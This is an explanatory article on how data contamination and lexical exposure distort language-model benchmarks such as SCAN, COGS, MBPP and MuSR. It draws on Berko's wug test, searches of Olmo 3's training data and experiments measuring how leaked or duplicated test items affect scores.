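# Data contamination and lexical exposure in benchmarks built from real words

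## How does a test of generalisation work, and why does the choice of words matter?

Data contamination and lexical exposure are two ways a language model's earlier training can distort a test of its abilities. Data contamination is the presence of the test's own items, or close equivalents, in the training data. Lexical exposure is a model's earlier encounters with a word and the contexts in which it occurs. Lexical exposure matters for benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models) that keep certain words out of certain contexts during training and then check whether a model can use them there anyway. Several well-known benchmarks of this kind use ordinary English words, and a model trained on web text has probably already seen those words in the withheld contexts.

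Researchers usually divide their examples into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which they hold back. A good score on the test set shows that the model can do more than repeat its training examples, but how much more depends on how different the two sets are. If the division is random, nearly every test item closely resembles examples in the training set. A test of generalisation deliberately makes the sets differ, so that the model can answer only by applying what it learned from different cases. These tests usually measure compositional generalisation, the ability to understand or produce new combinations of known parts.

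Current language models learn in stages, which complicates a test of generalisation. A model acquires most of its information about words in pretraining, which Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) describes as learning from the repeated prediction of tokens in vast amounts of text. Tokens are the units, often parts of words, that the model's tokeniser splits text into. The model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers. The university course notes *Introduction to Large Language Models* describe embeddings as points in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together. Finetuning then continues the training on a smaller set of examples for one task. A pretrained model therefore starts training on a benchmark with embeddings already shaped by millions of ordinary sentences.

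### The wug test

Psychologists faced the problem of earlier exposure long before language models existed. In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), Jean Berko tested whether young children have rules for English word endings or have only memorised the forms they hear. She showed picture cards to children between four and seven years old. One card showed a bird-like animal, which the experimenter called a "wug". The child then saw a picture of two of them and had to finish the sentence "There are two ...".

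Berko pointed out that a child who gives "witches" as the plural of "witch" may have memorised it. Because Berko made up the word "gutch", children could not have memorised its plural, so a child who answers "gutches" must have some general way of forming plurals.

On the wug card, 91% of the children gave the right answer. Berko pointed out that they needed only to know that an "s" or "z" sound belonged at the end, because English allows a "z" but not an "s" after the final sound of "wug". Words like "lun" and "tor" were harder, since English allows either sound after "n" and "r" (compare "hens" and "hence"). Even so, 86% of the children got "lun" right and 85% got "tor" right.

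Berko's most relevant result here came from comparing a real word with a similar invented one. When the children were shown one glass and then two, 91% said "glasses". When they were shown a "tass", a word she had modelled on "glass", only 36% said "tasses", and most of the rest left the word unchanged. Similarly, 73% of the children produced the past tense "melted", but only 33% produced the invented "motted". If Berko had tested only real words, she would have credited these children with rules that most of them could not yet apply to a new word.

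Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) reversed the example in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* to make their point about language models. If the card had shown a slug, the child could have correctly answered "slugs" either by applying a rule or by recalling a word they had heard before, so the answer would not be evidence of a rule.

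Researchers now give wug tests to language models, but "wug" has been in print for decades and is hardly new to them. Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues therefore made new sets of words in English, German, Tamil and Turkish for *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs* (2023). *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) compares people and models on a new 30-item version of the test.

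### SCAN and the missing "jump"

Two benchmarks of compositional generalisation, SCAN and COGS, use the logic of the wug test, but with real words instead of invented ones. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) observed that a person who learns an invented verb, "dax", immediately understands "dax twice" and "sing and dax". They built SCAN to test whether neural networks could do the same, but used the real verb "jump" in place of "dax".

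In SCAN, a model translates commands in simplified English into sequences of actions. "Jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK, where LTURN is a turn to the left. The commands use 13 words and the answers use six actions. A small grammar combines the words into 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct answer.

Lake and Baroni first divided the commands at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. Their best recurrent network, a type of neural network that processes a sequence one element at a time, answered 99.8% of the test commands correctly. This result is less impressive than it looks because a test command could combine phrases that the network had already seen in training. For example, each half of the test command "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" occurred 83 times in the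 training set.

For the harder test, they showed the network "jump" only by itself, paired with JUMP. They repeated this example until it made up about a tenth of all training presentations, to make sure the network learned it. The training set also contained the simple and complex commands for the other verbs, such as "walk", "run" and "look". They then tested the network on the complex commands with "jump", such as "jump twice". Anyone who knows what "run", "run twice" and "jump" mean should find this trivial, yet the best network got 1.2% right.

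When they withheld "turn left" in the same way, the best network got 90.3%. They suggested that the difference lay in the answers. Although "turn left" was missing from the complex commands in the training set, LTURN appeared throughout the answers, because "walk left" translates as LTURN WALK. The network therefore had plenty of evidence about how that action combines with others. JUMP appeared only in the answer to the bare command.

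They then added complex "jump" commands to the training set in increasing numbers. With eight different commands, the network answered 38.3% of the remaining ones correctly. With 16 it reached 77.8%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. Training on 32 different commands that used the withheld word in the withheld kind of context, each repeated many times, was enough to turn a near-total failure into a respectable score.

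### COGS and the hedgehog

SCAN covers a tiny piece of English. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) moved the same kind of test closer to natural language. The model has to turn an English sentence into a logical form, a formula that records who did what to whom. The training set has 24,155 examples, and the generalisation set has 1,000 for each of 21 kinds of gap between the two sets.

One of these gaps concerns the noun "hedgehog", which occurs in only one training sentence, as the subject, but occurs as an object in the generalisation set. The training example below is from Kim and Linzen, and the test item and its expected output are from Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues (2022), *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers*.

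| | Input | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A hedgehog ate the cake. | `*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)` |
| Test | The baby liked the hedgehog. | `*baby(x1); *hedgehog(x4); like.agent(x2, x1) AND like.theme(x2, x4)` |

In the formulas, the number after each x is a word's position in the sentence, counting from zero. In the test item, x1 is the baby, x2 is the event of liking and x4 is the hedgehog. An asterisk marks a noun with "the". The agent is the one who does something, and the theme is the one it happens to. The last part of the test formula therefore means that the baby liked the hedgehog.

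To produce this, the model has to put "hedgehog" in the theme position, where it never appears in the COGS training set. The set does contain thousands of sentences that show how objects work with other nouns, and the one sentence that shows what "hedgehog" contributes to a formula. The model has to combine these two kinds of evidence. An output counts as correct only if it matches the expected formula exactly.

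Kim and Linzen trained three networks on COGS without pretraining. The networks scored between 96% and 99% on ordinary test sentences without gaps, but averaged between 16% and 35% on the generalisation set.

The 21 gaps in COGS fall into two groups. Lexical generalisation means using a known word in a familiar structure where it has not occurred before. The hedgehog item is an example, since sentences with a subject, a verb and an object are common in the training set, but none has this noun in this position. Structural generalisation means handling a sentence structure that was not in the training set. For example, a phrase like "on the plate" attaches only to objects in the training sentences, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but the generalisation set includes sentences where such a phrase attaches to the subject, as in "The cake on the table burned". Other structural items nest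 phrases or clauses more deeply than any training sentence does.

Weißenhorn and colleagues regard lexical generalisation as the much weaker ability, since in COGS it only requires filling the slots of a fixed template. Results at the time supported this view. Models that convert one string of symbols into another learned to do well on the lexical items but stayed close to zero on the structural ones, while parsers with built-in grammatical structure scored above 98% overall.

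Only three of the 21 gaps are structural, so a model that solved every lexical item and failed every structural one would still score about 86%. An overall COGS score therefore mostly measures lexical generalisation, and the lexical items are the ones where a model's earlier exposure to a particular word could affect the result.

*Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) lists many methods that now achieve perfect or near-perfect scores on SCAN and COGS, and most of these methods rely on extra generated training examples or special architectures. One purpose-built system, in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), averaged 99.6% on SCAN after training on randomly generated grammars instead of SCAN's own examples. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a model had already been trained on the withheld words, but researchers have to rule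 out that explanation if the model was pretrained on web text.

### The assumption behind both designs

SCAN and COGS each deliberately keep certain words out of certain contexts in the training set. Both benchmarks assume that the learner has encountered these held-out words only in the training set, but the training set cannot enforce this. The assumption held for the networks in the two original papers, which started from random numbers and were trained only on the benchmark. "Hedgehog" was as new to them as "wug" was to the children in Berko's study, even though "hedgehog" is an English word, so the designers had no need to invent one.

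Pretraining breaks the assumption, as Kim and colleagues (two of the three had created COGS) argued using T5, a model pretrained on a large collection of web pages. T5's training data almost certainly includes "hedgehog" as an object, a use that COGS is designed to withhold. The data also contains the word far more than once, although COGS allows only one example, to test how much a learner can do with very little. When the researchers replaced the English words with invented ones, T5's scores fell.

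Both violations change something known to affect scores. SCAN's 32 extra "jump" commands showed this for the first. For the second, Kim and Linzen tried a version of COGS with 100 examples of each held-out word in its permitted context instead of one. The best average rose from 35% to 63%, and only the lexical items benefited. These extra examples came with answers, unlike sentences on web pages, so the experiments don't measure how much pretraining helps. They do show that the number and kind of encounters with a word are among the things these benchmarks have to hold fixed.

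Researchers still use both benchmarks with their English words on pretrained models. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) finetuned versions of the Llama and Qwen models, which scored between 81% and 84% on COGS. Their definition of a compositional test requires that the training and test sets share no combinations, but with these models that condition can hold only for the finetuning data. This matters little for their main comparison, between two ways of training the same pretrained models, because both start with the same exposure. It is a problem for anyone who uses these scores to measure how well the models combine words in ways that were absent from all their training data.

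### Contamination and lexical exposure

All of this can happen without data contamination, which is the presence of test items in a model's training data. Contamination can range from a single item to a whole dataset, and *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) includes work that also counts reworded and translated items. A training item that poses the same problem as a test item in different words is called a semantic duplicate. COGS would be contaminated for a given model if the model's pretraining text included "The baby liked the hedgehog" together with the formula in the table, or an obvious variant of the pair.

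Lexical exposure concerns the words in the test items. If a web page about garden wildlife mentions feeding a hedgehog, a model trained on that page has seen "hedgehog" as an object, even if nothing in the training data has any connection with COGS. Although the model has not seen the answer to a test item, it has seen the held-out word in a grammatical role that the benchmark's designers meant to withhold until the test.

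*Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?* (2026) describes a model finetuned to detect metaphorical uses of verbs, with some verbs kept out of the finetuning data altogether. On these held-out verbs, the model scored 0.672 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, against 0.500 for random guessing. It could not have learned those verbs from finetuning, but the researchers acknowledged that it might have learned them in pretraining. They checked whether it did better on held-out verbs that are more frequent in pretraining text and found no significant correlation. This is evidence against the simplest form of the worry, but it does not rule out an effect of pretraining, because a frequency count measures how often a verb occurs, not whether the model saw it used metaphorically.

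Contamination can also occur without lexical exposure. Suppose the COGS test items and their formulas had leaked into a model's pretraining data, and a tester then replaced "hedgehog" with "bahufowu", one of the invented words that Kim and colleagues used. "Bahufowu" would be new to the model, but the pretraining data would still contain the original item and its answer, which would differ from the new ones by only one word. A search of the data for "bahufowu" would find nothing, just as a search for leaked COGS items would miss the page about garden wildlife.

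## How much benchmark material is in web-scraped training data, and does it raise scores?

Researchers have found benchmark items in the training data of many language models, but they disagree about how much this contamination raises scores. They also differ in what they count as a copy. Some count only exact copies, which contain a test item word for word apart from formatting, while others also count rephrased copies and semantic duplicates.

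*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) counts a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. One example comes from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. The test item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the reference solution uses a loop. The researchers found a training document with a function that does the same job by calling itself on each inner list, and the two programs share hardly any text. The definition is broader than earlier ones because it also covers training items that pose a more general problem or supply the key insight.

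### Searching the training data

To find exact copies, developers usually look for n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words or tokens) that occur in both the benchmark and the training data. GPT-3's developers, for example, used sequences of 13. Searches for matching text produce false matches and miss some copies. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) searched the training data of two earlier Olmo models for the exact text of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. They found 24% of the questions in the data for OLMo 2 and 1% in the data for the original OLMo. Some of these matches were not evidence of contamination, because a question like "Which of the following statements is true?" can occur anywhere. The search also missed copies with slightly different formatting.

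The researchers suspected that the increase came partly from quality filters, the classifiers that developers often use to pick the best web pages for pretraining. To see how these classifiers treat benchmark items, they hid 35 items among 99,965 ordinary web documents and had four classifiers rank them all. The classifier used for OLMo 2 put all the hidden items from MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in the top 5%. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of documents, a leaked item among them makes up about 20 times as large a share of what remains.

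To find rephrased copies and semantic duplicates, researchers can use a model to compute embeddings of whole passages, then look for the training passages whose embeddings are closest to that of a test item. Many of these passages only share a topic with the item, so a second model, called the judge, compares each passage with the item and classifies it as a duplicate or not.

### The search of Olmo 3's training data

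Spiesberger and colleagues ran an embedding search on Olmo 3's published training data. They covered a random 1% of the pretraining data and all the data from the later training stages, about 260 gigabytes of text. For each test item, they took candidates from the 0.1% of training passages with the most similar embeddings, up to 100 from each of five datasets. They used Gemini 3 Flash to judge the pairs and a larger model, Gemini 3 Pro, to check those that Flash accepted.

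Researchers found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a competitive programming benchmark. The MBPP result is reliable because about 40% of the candidates sampled for that benchmark were duplicates. It is also unsurprising, since an entry-level programmer could solve these exercises and many programming tutorials cover the same material.

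The CodeForces figure is less certain. The researchers call it a lower bound because they searched only a fraction of the pretraining data and the judge missed some duplicates, including 30% of one looser kind in a check against 190 hand-labelled pairs. But the judge also accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. An item counts as contaminated if just one of its hundreds of candidates is accepted, so even a low rate of false positives could wrongly flag many items. The figure is a lower bound only if the second model caught most of these false positives.

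The search also found exact copies. ZebraLogic is a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported a score. At least 49.5% of its test set was in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the final training stage, which rewards good answers. The team has since fixed the error. Olmo 3's score on ZebraLogic rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the increase. If so, having about half of the test set in the training data raised the score by less than five percentage points.

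The researchers then tested whether standard decontamination filters would have removed the semantic duplicates. They reproduced the published methods of several developers and added some common alternatives:

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (matches of 50 characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 (matches of 13 tokens) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
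| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All the filters tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the filters because the Olmo team had already decontaminated the data, which may have removed some of the duplicates that a filter could catch before the search began. But thousands of developers' benchmark scores depend on filters of this type, which do little against duplicates that share no wording with the test.

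### Testing models whose data is closed

Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders can only test the finished model for signs that it has memorised a benchmark. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* with four recent base models, which are released without the later stages of training. They gave each model a few solved examples and a question from one of 20 benchmarks, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer, none of which were in the prompt.

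Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of HumanEval, a set of Python problems, often continuing through the test set in its original order. It even reproduced a typing error, "examble". The researchers also recalculated each model's average score with every leaked item marked wrong:

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
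|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. The lower score is a lower bound, though, because ERNIE could probably have solved many of the leaked problems without having seen them. The table shows how much of each score is in doubt, and the true inflation could be anywhere from zero to the full difference between the two scores.

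A complete match is usually strong evidence of a leak. WinoGrande is an exception because its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence can infer the other. All four models appeared to leak 13% to 14% of it. The absence of a match is much weaker evidence that an item didn't leak. A model may have memorised an item that this prompt doesn't elicit, and a model trained on a semantic duplicate would not be expected to reproduce the original wording.

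Other tests compare the original wording with altered versions. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) applied two such tests to seven recent models. The first checks whether a model does better on the original items than on nine paraphrases of each. It flagged 68% of model-language pairs for PAWS-X, an established benchmark, but 2% or less for newer ones such as INCLUDE and Global MMLU.

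In their second test, a model has to pick out the original item from a set of near-copies. The prompt names the benchmark, and changing that name from AfriMGSM to MGSM for the same 100 problems shifted recognition rates by 1 to 23 points, depending on the model. Different methods can also give contradictory results. Earlier studies had flagged all seven of the models they tested on the translation benchmark FLORES, while the paraphrase test flagged only 1.2% of combinations.

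Developers could answer many of these questions by searching their own data, but few report doing so. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that 87% gave no contamination analysis. The three that did all had downloadable weights.

### Memorising an item and profiting from it

A model can memorise a test item and still do no better on it. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, were the first to separate these two effects in a controlled experiment. They pretrained BERT, an early language model, on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled items from benchmarks such as SST-5, which asks how positive or negative a sentence is. Only half of the test items went into the pretraining data. To measure memorisation, they compared how well the pretrained model filled in the missing labels for the seen and unseen halves. They then finetuned the model on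 the task and measured exploitation, the difference between its scores on the two halves.

With 200 copies of the SST-5 data among 60 million tokens of Wikipedia, memorisation reached 60% and exploitation almost 40%. With 100 copies among 600 million tokens, memorisation was still 15%, but exploitation was below 1%. Exploitation also depended on when the copies appeared in pretraining. Copies in the first third produced up to 17% exploitation, while copies in the last third produced none, even though the model still memorised many of the labels. One reason is that training usually adjusts a model less and less as it goes on. When the adjustments stayed the same size, late copies had more effect.

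The results for ERNIE suggest a similar gap between reciting and answering. The model wrote out 80.1% of GSM8K with the correct answers, but marking those items wrong lowered its score by only 74 points. On about 6% of the test set, then, ERNIE could recite the problem and its correct answer but answered wrongly under normal test conditions.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied how contamination affects scores on problems that require a written solution. They pretrained small models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, on web text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Up to ten copies made little difference to the share of problems solved, but at around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. A hundred copies is a lot of text, about 140 million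 tokens, or roughly 2% of the training data for the largest model and 20% for the smallest.

These gains depended on the exact wording. Once the problems had different wording or numbers, the contaminated models solved almost none of them, just like the clean models. This shows that the models had memorised the solutions, but it is weak evidence about larger models, because a model that cannot do competition maths at all has no ability that extra examples could improve.

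### Gains on items that were never copied

Spiesberger and colleagues asked whether contamination can also help with items that have no copy in the training data. They used MBPP, ZebraLogic and the murder mysteries from MuSR, in which the model has to work out from a long story which of two suspects is guilty. They split each benchmark in half, finetuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half, with worked reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on both halves. For comparison, they also finetuned it on the training passages most similar to the benchmark items without being duplicates.

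| Finetuning data | MuSR (seen / unseen half) | ZebraLogic (seen / unseen half) | MBPP (seen / unseen half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 37% | 46% |
| Exact copies | 88% / 87% | 48% / 43% | 63% / 49% |
| Semantic duplicates | 86–88% / 86–88% | 28–39% / 28–37% | 55% / 54% |
| Similar non-duplicates | 65–69% | 23% | 49% |

On MuSR, every kind of copy raised accuracy by about 20 points, and the unseen half gained as much as the seen half. On MBPP, exact copies mainly helped on the copied items, while semantic duplicates raised accuracy on both halves by 7 to 9 points. That gain is less certain because it is only about twice the standard error of each score. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates did not help, and one heavily altered version made the model worse. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the test set.

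Passages that were merely similar to the test items gave no clear improvement on any benchmark. The researchers conclude that a shared topic is not enough to explain the gains. That seems right, but it doesn't show that duplicates are necessary. For the unseen half of MuSR, duplicates of the other half are practice problems of the same type with worked solutions. The similar passages didn't provide this practice, because the researchers found nothing resembling a MuSR problem in the data they searched. New murder mysteries that duplicated none of the test items would have been a better comparison.

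A second experiment used a more realistic dose. Since about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training passages were duplicates in the case of MBPP, the researchers estimated a natural rate of 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples for each test item. They applied this rate to MuSR by taking 10,000 ordinary finetuning examples and replacing 500 of them with duplicates, four for each of 125 test items. After ten passes through the data, three models did better than versions finetuned only on ordinary examples:

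| Model | Gain on seen half | Gain on unseen half |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

Olmo's gain on the unseen half was absent after five passes and came partly from a fall in the clean model's score. The two Qwen models showed the effect earlier and more clearly. The contamination rate is "natural" only in a limited sense, because it comes from MBPP, whose exercises are unusually common, and the researchers found no duplicates of MuSR. They also duplicated 125 items at once, so murder mysteries made up 5% of the finetuning data.

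The researchers call these gains shallow generalisation, meaning that they extend to other items in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The evidence that they don't extend to related benchmarks is weak, as the researchers acknowledge. For MuSR, the related benchmark was a set of detective stories on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, barely above the 24% expected from guessing. For ZebraLogic, it was a set of science questions. The most suitable comparison was between MBPP and HumanEval, which are both sets of Python problems. Finetuning on semantic duplicates of MBPP items raised the HumanEval score from 55% to 67%, so the model had apparently learned something more general about programming.

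### Evidence that contamination matters little

Godey and colleagues deliberately contaminated Garlic, a variant of their Gaperon family of French and English models, by continuing its pretraining on a mixture that included the test sets of the benchmarks they were using. They expected massive gains but did not get them. For the model with 8 billion parameters, test data had to make up 16% of the mixture before its average score matched that of Qwen2-7B, an ordinary competitor. Even at higher proportions, which meant hundreds of passes through the test sets, the model did not reach perfect scores. The researchers suggest that the rest of the mixture kept it from memorising the tests completely.

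The effect was much larger in their biggest model. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the Garlic variant scored 39.1% against the uncontaminated variant's 38.8% at 1.5 billion parameters, 59.2% against 54.9% at 8 billion, and 70.9% against 55.9% at 24 billion. Garlic's score also rose by up to 17 points on CareQA, a set of healthcare questions that the researchers had left out of the mixture, but its scores on three other left-out benchmarks changed by less than four points.

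Some developers report that removing contaminated items barely changes their scores. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, searched their small model's training data for items from eight benchmarks and recalculated the scores without the items they found. The largest drop was 1.7 points, on GSM8K, and the score on MBPP rose by 2.3 points. They concluded that contamination had little effect on their results, but they used embedding search only on the finetuning data, so they could have missed semantic duplicates in the 6.2 trillion tokens of pretraining data.

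Comparing scores on the full and cleaned test sets can also understate the effect of contamination. If duplicates of some items in the training data raise scores on the rest of the benchmark, as they did on MuSR, then the score on the cleaned test set is inflated too. Removing the contaminated items would leave the score almost unchanged, however much contamination had raised it.

A large score difference between leaked and clean items can overstate the effect of contamination. Godey and colleagues found that ten models scored 4 to 8.5 points higher on the MMLU questions that occur in OLMo 2's training data than on the rest. Most of these models had different training data, so either the same questions had leaked into many datasets or these questions were easier.

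*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that averages can also hide errors in methods that try to stop a contaminated model from reciting memorised answers. If such a method leaves scores on half of the questions inflated and pushes scores on the other half too low by the same amount, the average will match a clean model's even though the result for every question is wrong.

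The benefit of contamination can also fade as training continues. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that the effect grew with the number of copies and shrank as the model trained on more data, though with 144 repetitions it was still detectable at the end of training. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that adding fresh text diluted the effect of the copied test set.

However, contamination can still raise scores after its initial effect has faded. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) added five copies of the test sets during pretraining. Scores jumped, then fell back to the level of a clean model. When both models were later finetuned on the task, the contaminated one regained an advantage.

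### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how many benchmark copies are in the training data and when in training they appear. A few copies followed by a lot of new text have little visible effect, while copies in the finetuning data can have a large one. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model finetuned on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks scored 10.8 points higher on average than one finetuned on 15,000 clean examples. Finetuning on 1.2 million clean examples raised scores even more, to about 8 points above the contaminated model.

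Later training can either revive or erase what a model has memorised, so a base model's score may be a poor guide to how contamination affects the finished model. In one study, finetuning restored the advantage of five copies. In the small models of Schaeffer and colleagues, finetuning on MATH's separate training set reduced the advantage from heavy contamination, apparently by erasing the memorised solutions.

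Model ability probably matters too. The small models that memorised MATH gained nothing on rephrased problems, whereas models with 7 to 9 billion parameters learned from semantic duplicates and did better on new items of the same type. No one has varied model size while holding everything else in these two experiments constant, so this explanation is a guess.

Researchers also measure different effects. Comparing leaked items with clean ones in the same model captures only the benefit of having seen those items, while comparing a contaminated model with a clean one also captures any benefit that spreads across the benchmark. To measure both, researchers would need to pretrain and finetune two models that differ only in whether their data contains copies of benchmark items, at the rates measured for that benchmark. They could then test both models on the copied items, on new items of the same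 type and on a related benchmark within the models' ability. If the contaminated model did better only on the copied items, it would have memorised them. If it also did better on the new items but not on the related benchmark, it would have learned to do the original benchmark. If it did better on all three, the copies would have taught it a more general skill.

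## How can ordinary words spoil a test that has never leaked?

A developer could remove every copy and semantic duplicate of a benchmark from a model's training data and still get a misleading score, because ordinary text contains the benchmark's words in the contexts the benchmark is meant to withhold. Kim and colleagues made this argument in 2022 using models that are now outdated, but it applies to any model trained on a lot of English text.

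### The argument from lexical exposure

The argument has four steps:

1. A correct answer about a word in a withheld context is evidence of generalisation only if the model could not have learned about the word in that context directly.
2. The benchmark's designers control the benchmark's own training set and nothing else.
3. A pretrained model has almost certainly read the word in the withheld context, and has read it far more often than the training set allows.
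4. A correct answer from a pretrained model may therefore come from earlier exposure, so it is not good evidence of generalisation.

Kim and colleagues did not count sentences to support their claim about pretraining text. The claim is hard to doubt for a common noun like "hedgehog" but less obvious for some of the verbs in COGS. One item requires the model to understand "teleported the cake to Isabella" after training on "teleported Liam the cookie", and someone would have to search the pretraining data to find out how often it describes teleporting something to someone.

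T5 may well be able to work out how to use a noun as an object after seeing it once as a subject. Its score on COGS doesn't show that it can, because T5 could get that score without working it out.

Familiar words may also lower scores. A computer program generated the sentences in COGS with little regard for plausibility, so they include "A hero shortened Lina" and "The hippo decomposed". When Kim and Linzen published the benchmark, they warned that such sentences might cause problems for models pretrained on real language. Pretraining on text about hippos may lead a model to treat the second sentence as unlikely, a bias absent from a model that starts with random weights.

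### What 99 more examples do

More examples of a held-out word can help even if none of them shows the withheld context, as Kim and Linzen found when they raised the number from one to 100. The table shows the accuracy of their three networks, which had no pretraining, on some of the 21 gaps. One of the three is a Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models:

| Gap between training and test | Transformer, 1 → 100 examples | Two-way recurrent network | One-way recurrent network |
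|---|---|---|---|
| Noun seen as subject, tested as object ("hedgehog") | 31% → 86% | 5% → 93% | 18% → 91% |
| Noun seen as object, tested as subject | 87% → 86% | 28% → 98% | 51% → 97% |
| Noun seen only by itself, tested as object | 6% → 82% | 5% → 5% | 1% → 1% |
| Verb seen in the active, tested in the passive | 99% → 99% | 45% → 100% | 48% → 100% |
| "On the table" attached to a subject (structural) | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
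| All 21 gaps | 35% → 63% | 16% → 50% | 32% → 54% |

None of the extra examples showed "hedgehog" as an object, yet all three networks went from mostly failing the hedgehog items to mostly solving them. So a model can do much better on the withheld context without training on it, as long as the word appears often enough elsewhere in its training data. The kind of example also matters, since extra examples of a noun by itself helped the Transformer but not the recurrent networks.

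Kim and Linzen limited COGS to one example because people need very few. They cited an experiment in which children just under three years old could use an invented verb in the passive after hearing it eight times in the active. A model that needs a hundred examples, or a web-sized collection of text, may reach the same answer as the children, but it has not shown that it can learn from so little.

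Some later studies also link a model's success to how often the material appeared in its training data. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) found this link in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, when testing only combinations absent from its pretraining data. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that language models scored higher on all ten benchmarks tested when the vocabulary of their training corpus matched the benchmark more closely. A corpus that shares a benchmark's words probably also shares its subject matter, so this second result is not purely about words.

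### How a familiar word gets the right treatment

These gains most likely come from embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent words instead of their spellings. When finetuning trains the network to put a cat that follows "liked" in the theme position, it adjusts the network's calculations for the embedding of "cat". The same calculations then give similar results for any word with a similar embedding. If the embedding of "hedgehog" is close to that of "cat", the model will put a hedgehog in the theme position too, without any example of a hedgehog there.

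*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that words such as "king" and "queen" get similar embeddings because they occur in similar contexts. Pretraining puts the embeddings of "hedgehog" and "cat" close together for the same reason, since both animals eat, sleep and have owners. But in a network trained only on COGS, the embedding of "hedgehog" starts as random numbers, and training on a single sentence has to move it close to the embeddings of other nouns.

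If this is right, deleting every sentence with "hedgehog" as an object from the pretraining data would not restore the test, because the remaining sentences would still show that "hedgehog" behaves like other animal nouns. Applying a general rule to a new combination is a kind of generalisation, but the model would skip the hard part of the test, which is to work out from one example what kind of word "hedgehog" is.

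*Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence for this explanation from networks trained on SCAN without pretraining. SCAN's training set has only three verbs that appear in longer commands. The researchers added more such verbs, including "swim" and "clap", without making the training set larger, and still showed "jump" only by itself. As the number of other verbs grew, accuracy on the "jump" commands rose until it was almost perfect.

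They then compared the networks' embeddings and found that, with more verbs in the training set, the embedding of "jump" was closer to those of the other verbs by all three distance measures. They offered this as a possible reason for the improvement, but did not test whether moving the embedding directly would improve accuracy. The extra verbs also had to appear in several commands each. When most of them appeared in only one, the networks still struggled with "jump".

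This experiment is also evidence against attributing too much to exposure. These networks were not trained on the withheld "jump" commands but still solved them. SCAN's original training set made the task unusually hard because it had only three verbs to learn from.

In *Disentangled Sequence to Sequence Learning for Compositional Generalization*, Zheng and Lapata (2021) trained a Transformer on COGS, starting with GloVe, a published set of embeddings based on which words occur near each other in a large collection of text outside the benchmark. The Transformer scored 85.5%, and a fully pretrained T5 scored 85.9%. Both models solved nearly all the lexical items. Zheng and Lapata suggested that pretrained embeddings capture the grammatical roles that words like "cat" and "dog" share, so a model can treat them alike.

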